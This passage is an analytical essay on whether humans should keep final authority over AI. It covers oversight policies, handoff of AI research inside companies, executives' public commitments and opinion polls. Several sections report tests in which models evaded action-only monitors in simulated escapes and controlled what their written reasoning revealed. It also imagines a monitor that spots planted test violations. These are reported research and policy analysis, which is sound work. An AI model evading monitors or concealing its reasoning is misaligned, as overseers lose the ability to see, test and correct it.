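Lawmakers worried about machines making decisions often require a person to check the decisions. In 2022 the American researcher Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He found that they relied on abilities the evidence suggested people lack, such as spotting a program's mistakes and giving its advice the right weight. He also thought the policies did harm, because officials could defend a faulty program by pointing out that a human made the final decision. Green wanted agencies to show that a program was suitable and that the proposed oversight would work, and then get public approval, before using the program.

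Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone's 2024 paper *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with an AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. Adding the AI helped when people were the better of the two, but adding people made the results worse when the AI was better. This fits Adelstein's example of the beginner with a veto over Magnus Carlsen's moves. The finding bears mainly on Anna's view, since Peter never claimed that people would use the switch well. But it should worry him too, because a veto is little use to people who can't tell when to use it.

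Those experiments mostly involved one person and one recommendation. The leading AI companies now run agents that work for hours on their own, and people track them largely by using other AIs as monitors. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses "monitorability" to mean how well people can tell, from an AI's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as they intended. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers know little about their limits.

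AISI warned in May 2026 that the foundations of this kind of oversight might erode. Since then, its researchers have measured the properties that make models monitorable as part of testing frontier models before release. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

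AISI's summary for general readers, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), reports that newer models solve more hard problems without writing out their reasoning, so a monitor has less to read. They have also become better at controlling, when asked, what their written reasoning shows. When researchers told models to escape from weakly protected simulated environments, recent models succeeded more often than older ones in getting past a monitor that could see only their actions. AISI thinks no other method can yet fully replace reading a model's reasoning.

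These tests measure what models can do under instruction, so they don't show that models are hiding anything in ordinary use. The trend could also change, since companies could train models whose reasoning is easier to read, and governments could require them to. But for Ruth the results are close to decisive for now, because inspectors who are less and less able to see what an AI is doing can hardly certify that its values are good. Peter worries instead that even a perfectly honest AI leaves citizens with authority in name only if nobody can follow what it does well enough to disagree.

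### Handoff inside the AI companies

AI companies are probably further along than anyone else in handing work to AIs, because AI is good at the work these companies do. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) work at Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, they use "handoff" to mean the transfer of all AI research and development to agents inside the company, including decisions about whether a model is safe and whether to release it.

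Pistillo and colleagues expect handoff to proceed in stages. At first, AI agents assist human staff. As the agents improve and multiply, other work speeds up and the tasks people have kept become the bottleneck. Competition and better technology then push companies to hand over those tasks too, until no human remains in the loop. The decisions people most want to keep, such as whether to release a model, are the ones that would delay the rest of the work. Pistillo and colleagues want governments to find out quickly how much of this work companies have automated.

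The available figures suggest rapid change. According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, Anthropic reported in August 2026 that AIs were completing 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop, records that some observers expected such a change to impair people's ability to understand and control AI, while others saw it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

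The 26% is a share of the work, and people at Anthropic still choose what the company does and whether to release a model. A company could automate 99% of its research and still make those decisions itself, much as the city council can let an AI run its water system. But the people deciding would still need to know enough to do so, and that would become harder as the automated research sped up.

Outsiders who might check AI companies have had trouble getting access. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced in November that six Apollo staff would work inside OpenAI for four months, looking for attempts by models to subvert the controls on them or on their successors during training, testing and internal use. OpenAI agreed that Apollo could publish the conditions and limits of its work. Less than three weeks later, Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed the pilot,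 which might prevent it from reaching a definite finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo's right to publish the limits let the public learn of the problem but didn't secure the access.

Some weaknesses are easier to fix. Gioino (2026), in *We can't trust them completely*, reports that the research fellows Alan Chan and Sam Manning say companies have often not deployed safeguards on the models they use internally. Leaving a safeguard off is a choice that a law could change, so it doesn't show that human control is impossible.

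### Is there a stable alternative to handover?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thinks that oversight of this kind will not be enough once a superintelligence exists, so he sees no stable alternative to handover except not building one. Many AI executives now say they oppose handover, but Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *AI #197* that "Handover is not the plan" is not a plan. He concludes that if nobody has a good plan even for an aligned superintelligence, companies shouldn't be trying to build one.

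His claim rests on a search that has found nothing so far, which is weaker than a proof that nothing exists. His alternative, a ban on building superintelligence, would also be hard to sustain. The competition that would push a country to hand decisions to a superintelligence would also push it to build one, and the ban would have to hold for as long as anybody had the means to build one.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak believes people can stay in charge without a ban. On Mowshowitz's account, Barak would use AIs to monitor and control other AIs, and would make sure that aligned AIs stayed ahead of misaligned ones and could keep them too weak to endanger the world. Barak thinks people will quickly lose control on the present path, so his proposal needs a limit on how fast AI progresses. He doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

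An example shows why the pace matters. Suppose monitors miss one dangerous attempt in a thousand. If there are 100 attempts in a year, the monitors have about a 90% chance of catching them all. If there are 10,000, the chance is about 1 in 22,000. Monitors would have to become about a hundred times more reliable to get back to 90%, and researchers would need time to improve them that much.

Even if Barak's plan worked, people might not keep final authority. If they couldn't understand what the AIs were doing, they would depend on aligned monitors to tell them when to intervene. They could still test the monitors, for example by planting violations and counting how many the monitors reported. But a monitor that understood the situation far better than its testers might recognise the planted violations, and then the testers would be relying on its good values again.

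To prevent the situation from arising, Aguirre proposes that governments "close the gates" to AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and that they cap the computing power anyone may use to train or run a model. People could still build very capable tools, such as a program that designs drugs but can't run a company. His case rests partly on how he expects the current race to end. It could be stopped by agreement or by force, or the competitors could destroy one another's ability to continue. One side could also win and then stop the others, but he thinks this would look so threatening to nuclear-armed rivals that they would attack first. If several competitors reached superintelligence at about the same time, he thinks the race would end with AI in control or in another war.

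A cap on computing power would be easier to enforce than a veto over a superintelligence in one important way. Inspectors would have to monitor people, chips and power stations, which they already know how to do, rather than a mind that might understand them better than they understood it. But a fixed cap would become less effective as AI methods improved. If engineers halved the computing power needed for a given ability every year, after five years the cap would allow abilities that need 32 times as much computing power today. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap, despite growing resistance from people who wanted the next model.

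People would also have to limit how much they relied on AIs that were legal. A commenter on *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* compares human skill in making decisions to a stock that people draw down after a handoff. People may still sound competent when they review an AI's work long after they have lost the ability to do it themselves, and when the AI does well, training people to do the work looks like a waste of money. Suppose a city has 40 water engineers, spread evenly over forty-year careers, and stops hiring when it gets its AI. Thirty years later it has ten left, all within ten years of retirement. If it kept hiring a few engineers and had them run the system without the AI for a week each year, the council could still stop using the AI. This would cost money every year and rarely improve the water.

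### From a veto to a limit on building

Claims that handover is inevitable often rely on the weaker claim that it is possible. A commenter on *Types of Handoff to AIs* notices people moving from the thought that AIs running an automated economy could take over if they all suddenly coordinated to the conclusion that people will inevitably do something very risky. A company's employees could destroy it tomorrow if they all decided to, and its shareholders rarely check on them, but hardly anyone would say that the shareholders had handed the company over. The employees have strong incentives not to destroy it. Whether AIs would face similar incentives is an open question, and Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to fear that the incentives would point the other way.

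Even if the strong claim is true, and people can't both build a superintelligence and keep final authority over it, the principle still matters. Someone who promises to drive a friend to hospital tonight and then drinks a bottle of wine can't keep the promise, but the promise still holds because they could have chosen not to drink. If final authority is worth keeping and a superintelligence would end it, people have a reason not to build one. Sparrow reached this conclusion from the value of freedom alone, and a bill introduced in the US Congress in September 2026 would put a similar limit into law.

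This changes what Peter has to defend, because a limit on building gives up benefits every day, while a veto over an AI seems to sacrifice little until someone uses it. If a superintelligence could cure cancer ten years sooner, people would die because of the limit, and Peter would have to accept those deaths on behalf of people who disagree with him. Defenders of the limit can reply that narrower tools might find many of the same cures. They can also reply, as Ruth does, that nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligence safe, but that wouldn't apply to the benevolent AI. If narrower tools also fell far short, the case for a limit would rest on the value of self-government and freedom.

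The critic might reply that people can't refrain from building it either, and for most individuals this is true. A voter in Portugal can't stop a laboratory in California, and even the laboratory's head may think that someone else would go ahead. But governments acting together have limited other dangerous technologies, though imperfectly. If they couldn't limit this one, nobody would have a duty to prevent handover, but people would still have reason to delay it and to insist on a mandate that expires. They could also keep enough engineers and officials to make taking power back a real option.

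### Does inevitability make AI rule legitimate?

A country under foreign occupation may be unable to drive the army out, but that doesn't give the army a right to govern. The same is true of an AI that nobody can resist. If people could never regain final authority, telling them to regain it would be pointless, but the AI would still need some other basis for a right to rule them, such as consent or good results.

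If handover to AI were inevitable, consent to it would be harder to obtain. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume imagined a man carried onto a ship while asleep, who can leave only by jumping into the sea and drowning. Hume thought it absurd to say that the man freely consents to the captain's rule by staying on board. If voters believed that handover would happen however they voted, even a vote of ten million to none would be much like the man's staying on board. Supporters who want the AI to rule by consent therefore have a reason to hope that the critic is wrong.

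The objection is more useful to an instrumentalist, because showing that human government isn't feasible rules out an alternative to AI rule. Anna might therefore accept AI rule even if she doubted that the AI would govern well. But her conclusion would depend on a forecast that people could neither limit what companies build nor keep a working switch, and people who accepted that forecast too early would help make it true.

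## Who has endorsed the principle, and in what form

Governments and AI companies will have a large say in whether a handover happens, and many of their leaders have promised to keep humans in control. Anna, Peter and Ruth could all sign most of these promises. To tell which view a promise expresses, one can ask whether the reason for it, like Peter's, would still hold if an AI's values were proven good. Some promises come with no clear reason, and readers can't tell from the wording alone whether they would ever lapse.

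### Laws and declarations

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The Act treats AI that keeps a water supply safe as high-risk, so Article 14 could apply to the city council's system. The person overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, notice when they are trusting it too much, reverse its output and stop it. This oversight aims to "prevent or minimise the risks to health, safety or fundamental rights" and must be proportionate to the risk. An AI that posed almost no risk would need very little oversight, so Article 14 is a transitional safeguard. It gives the power to stop the system to the engineer operating it. Residents get no new power to dismiss the AI, though their representatives can still change the law.

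The nonbinding 2021 *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* came closer to a standing principle. UNESCO's member states agreed in it that people may cede control to AI in limited contexts, but that an AI system "can never replace ultimate human responsibility and accountability". The word "never" allows no exception for an AI that proves reliable. But human responsibility doesn't guarantee human authority, because the people who set up an AI guardian could be responsible for it even if nobody could remove it.

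On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham's demand has no end date, which suggests a standing principle, but his warning was about safety. He fears that AI may soon start to improve itself without human direction, a worry Anna would drop if the improved AI were known to be good.

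In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. It would prevent superintelligence from being built rather than give people final authority over it. Sparrow could support the ban for the sake of freedom and Ruth for the sake of safety, so the ban itself doesn't establish human authority as either a standing principle or a safeguard.

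An earlier call for a ban, the *Statement on Superintelligence* published by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, did specify when the ban should end. It asks for a prohibition "not lifted before" scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports it. The first condition concerns safety, but the second would keep the ban in place until the public supported the work, even if scientists were already satisfied, which is closer to Peter's view. He would still want to know whether the public could change its mind once the superintelligence existed.

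### The dispute of November 2026

The executives' quarrel grew out of a lecture that Dean Ball of OpenAI gave at Harvard on 22 October. The Harvard Crimson reports that he told the audience, "I reject the forfeiture of human primacy." He argued that believers in the "silent consensus" had overestimated how fast AI would displace people, because five or ten years ago they would have expected AI as capable as today's to have caused far more unemployment than it has. This argument concerns the pace of displacement and doesn't show that displacement won't come. Ball admitted that he might be wrong, and that many basic principles of liberalism might have to be abandoned if AI-run companies began to outcompete human ones. That might change his mind, though proof that an AI had good values apparently would not.

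Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the UN Security Council in September that autonomous systems could make decisions people no longer understood or controlled. In November he went further at a New York Times conference and called a gradual handover of society's future to AI a "terrible idea", according to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. He also said that if curing cancer meant people would "lose all agency and control and voice in the future", that was "a terrible sales pitch". The sales pitch comment is about what the public will accept, but "terrible idea" is a judgement about handover itself, and nothing in his remark limits it to AIs that people can't trust.

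On 22 November, just after Anthropic announced a breakthrough on a famous mathematical problem, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on X, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Wang also found it hard to imagine humans controlling unrestrained self-improvement by AI. That concern is a reason for a safeguard, but his rejection of handover doesn't depend on it.

Neither Altman nor Wang named Anthropic. Three days after Wang's post, Mills (2026) reported in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, an article for the news site Axios, that they were arguing against a common view inside that company. Unnamed people familiar with its internal discussions told her that some employees had reached a consensus that humanity would, and in many cases should, hand over authority to superintelligent systems. Mills also cited an old Anthropic slide, revealed in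 a lawsuit, that described the company's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". The phrase is hard to interpret, since whoever controls the box may still have final authority. Mowshowitz traces the slide to a 2023 presentation on Anthropic's safety policy and doubts that the company fully approved it.

Mills supported her account of Dario Amodei's views with his on-the-record remarks. In a New York Times interview in February, he said that people would "really want to turn it over" to AI where lives or safety were at stake, once society had time to adapt. The same month he said that fully autonomous weapons might eventually be necessary to defend democracy if its adversaries deployed them first. In 2024 he predicted that AIs would lead scientific research and tell humans what to do. In an essay that year he described one possible economy in which AIs distributed resources according to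 what they thought it made sense to reward in people, perhaps by standards derived from human values. But he also expects "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", including some in which AI would decide better.

Amodei replied within hours that it was absurd to suggest he believed people should "surrender human free will". The phrase echoed the headline of Mills's article, but the article attributed the worry about free will to critics, who thought the view inside Anthropic could lead people to forfeit it. Mills reported a willingness inside Anthropic to give up some decision-making power, which is a much weaker claim. Amodei also rejected the stronger form of handover, calling it a terrible idea to hand governance to AI. He wrote that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination" for the sake of efficiency or security. According to Castro, he compared the question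 to old arguments about autocracy, in which greater efficiency doesn't justify giving up self-determination.

This is the clearest statement of a standing principle by any of the executives, because the objection would hold even if an autocrat were well-intentioned and efficient. On a different question, Amodei offered only a safeguard, writing that people might want limits on AI that builds its own successors because Anthropic didn't expect it to be safe for its model Claude to do so fully autonomously. In the document it published in January 2026 to set out Claude's values, Anthropic likewise asks the model not to undermine human oversight during the current phase of AI development.

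The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks. He accused some unnamed chief executives of repeating slogans about human control while building the same kind of products as everyone else. Constantin's *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, agreed with him about the slogans. Suleyman's agreement concerns rivals' rhetoric and doesn't show what limits he would set on AI authority. Elon Musk, who has long predicted that superintelligence will make people "like pet Labradors", reposted Amodei's statement with the word "Interesting". Musk's prediction, like Minsky's, is compatible with any view about whether people ought to keep control.

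Connor Williams did not believe the denial. Two weeks before publishing his doubts, he had argued in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) that effective altruism, a charitable movement with many members in AI safety, was too open to giving AI the future. On 5 December, Williams wrote that support for handover could reasonably be inferred from Amodei's writing and from much more explicit statements by other leaders at Anthropic. The other leaders' statements are good evidence of their own views but weaker evidence of Amodei's. Williams also cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover, which is one observer's impression.

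Mowshowitz, who opposes handover, found Amodei's reply consistent with his other public statements. He also thought the Axios framing uncharitable, because everyone who uses an AI agent gives it some power to decide. In the published record, Amodei says that AI should not govern, while some of his employees reportedly think it should, at least in many cases. Any claim that he privately agrees with them is a guess.

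### Governing and completing a task

Amodei's defence depends on distinguishing between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a particular task, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He said he had mixed views about automating tasks because it could save lives but also eliminate jobs faster than people could adapt.

The line between completing a task and governing is clear in easy cases. An AI that calculates someone's tax bill is completing a task, while one that decides what taxes are for is governing. Designing a cancer drug is also a task, but deciding how much a country spends on cancer rather than on schools is governing. The life-critical cases Amodei mentions can fall on the permitted side, since a car that brakes for a child makes a life-critical decision without governing anyone. UNESCO's Recommendation is stricter, holding that as a rule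 people should not cede life and death decisions to AI.

His other examples are harder to classify. An AI that chose what to reward people for would be deciding who gets what, which is one of the main things governments do. An autonomous weapon completes a task each time it fires, but thousands of decisions to fire in an hour could turn a border incident into a war that no minister chose.

Amodei's line also differs from the principle of human final authority. If he means that AI should never govern, his line rules out a central bank run by an AI under a law that parliament can repeal, which the principle allows. But a country that never appointed an AI to govern could still automate one task after another until it couldn't run anything without AI. Amodei's proposed limits on the pace of automation would help with that, but testing whether people can still take the work back would be more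 direct.

He also wrote that "legitimate democratic processes" should govern AI. Lovely objects that nobody voted for companies to build machines that replace people, and that voters would refuse if asked. The phrase also leaves open what should happen if a democratic process chose to hand control to AI permanently. Amodei's comparison with autocracy suggests that he would reject that choice, since voters can also elect a dictator.

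### Religious grounds

Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland and a possible candidate for president in 2028, gave a different reason in the same week as the Axios report. Mills quotes him as saying that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents".

Moore was referring to the first chapter of Genesis, in which God tells the first humans to rule over the fish, the birds and every other living creature. The passage supports human final authority over AI only if people hold this dominion in trust and may not pass it on. Many Jews and Christians do think of it as a kind of stewardship. If people may not pass it on, they could not give final authority to an AI, however good the AI was. This is a standing principle, and unlike the argument from self-government, it would reserve final authority for humans even if some AIs were persons.

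The Genesis passage granting humans dominion says much less about which humans should rule. In the seventeenth century the English royalist Robert Filmer used it to defend absolute monarchy, arguing that kings had inherited Adam's dominion. Locke replied that God had given dominion to mankind in common, and over animals rather than other people. Moore's argument supports popular control as well as human control only on Locke's reading. The law in Deuteronomy that lets the Israelites appoint a king, but only from among their own people, may be a more direct text.

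Pope Francis told G7 leaders in June 2024 that making people depend on the choices of machines would condemn humanity to a future without hope. He asked for proper human control over the choices of AI programs because "human dignity itself depends on it". Someone who doesn't accept scripture can still agree with that reason, whereas a reason that rests on scripture alone would fail Rawls's test for public reasons among citizens who don't share a faith, even if they agree with its conclusion. A supporter of handing authority to AI will still ask why a person governed well by AI has less dignity than one governed badly by people.

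The table sorts the commitments by the reasons their makers gave.

| Commitment | Operative words | Reason given | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 (2024) | "prevent or minimise the risks" | Harm to health, safety and rights | Transitional safeguard |
| UNESCO Recommendation (2021) | AI "can never replace ultimate human responsibility" | Someone must answer for results | Standing, but about responsibility |
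| *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) | "not lifted before" | Safety, and the public's support | Safeguard, with a demand for consent |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (2026) | Outlaws superintelligent AI | Fits either view | Neither |
| Burnham (2026) | "humans must remain in control of AI" | AI may soon improve itself undirected | Standing in wording, safeguard in reason |
| Ball (2026) | "I reject the forfeiture of human primacy" | The value of human primacy | Standing, unless competition defeats it |
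| Altman (2026) | "terrible idea" | Loss of agency and voice | Probably standing |
| Wang (2026) | "We should not be okay with a 'handover'" | Partly, doubt about controlling AI | Unclear |
| Amodei (2026) | "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination" | The case against autocracy | Standing on government, safeguard on AI that builds AI |
| Moore (2026) | "not to robots, not to agents" | God's grant of dominion | Standing |
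| Pope Francis (2024) | "human dignity itself depends on it" | Dignity | Standing |

The standing commitments in the table are all speeches, posts or a non-binding recommendation. Its only binding law is a safeguard.

### What the public thinks

Williams calls handover extremely unpopular and links the claim to a poll that Teslo (2026) published in *Building an unpopular world* on 28 November. Blue Rose Research asked just over 2,000 people, chosen to represent American adults, about futures that the AI companies would count as successes. It found that 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions, 67% had a negative view of a future run by AI, and 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI. The margin of error for a sample of that size is about two percentage points, so these are clear majorities.

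The principle doesn't require humans to make every major decision, so some of the 68% might vote against an arrangement that Peter would accept. Respondents may also not have believed in the futures that Blue Rose described. Ruth would reject a world run by superintelligent AI even if the pollster described it as kind.

Other American polls asked broader questions. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports a survey by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, in which about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same about protecting workers. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026, in which between 55% and 77% of adults thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down.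 Each pollster worded the question differently, and none of the answers shows who people think should have the last word.

To measure support for the standing principle, a pollster would have to ask whether people should be able to dismiss a governing AI today, and whether they should keep that power even if everyone knew that the AI had good values and better judgement than any government. If 80% said yes to the first question and 45% to the second, the 35-point difference would be roughly the share of people who, like Anna, support the power today but not under those conditions.

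Europeans have sometimes expressed much more support for AI in government. In January 2021 the Center for the Governance of Change at IE University in Spain surveyed 2,769 people in eleven countries. It asked how they felt about reducing the number of members of parliament and giving those seats to an algorithm with access to respondents' data. In Europe 51% were in favour, with support reaching 66% in Spain and 59% in Italy, while 69% in Britain were against. Outside Europe, 75% of Chinese respondents were in favour and 60% of Americans were against. With about 250 people per country, each national figure has a margin of error of about six points.

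These answers don't contradict the Blue Rose poll, because giving an algorithm some seats in a parliament that voters can still replace isn't a permanent handover and may not breach the principle. Respondents may also have supported the idea because they disliked their politicians. And they answered in early 2021, when hardly anyone had used an AI that could hold a conversation.

Even a perfectly worded poll would measure only what people accept, not who has the right to rule. Respondents answer alone, often without having thought about the question, and their answers decide nothing. Polling at 60% wouldn't entitle a party to form a government, and 75% support for algorithms in parliament doesn't entitle an algorithm to a seat. Majority opinion against AI doesn't prove that AI rule would be illegitimate, either. In February 1959, 67% of the Swiss men who voted in a referendum refused to give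 women the vote in national elections, which didn't show that women had no right to it. In the Blue Rose poll, 72% of Americans opposed legal rights for AI. If some AIs turn out to be persons, that majority may be wrong in a similar way.

Polls still matter to supporters who want an AI to rule by consent. If the Blue Rose figures are right, these supporters would first have to change the minds of many Americans, and a handover before then would go against the wishes of most of the people living under it.
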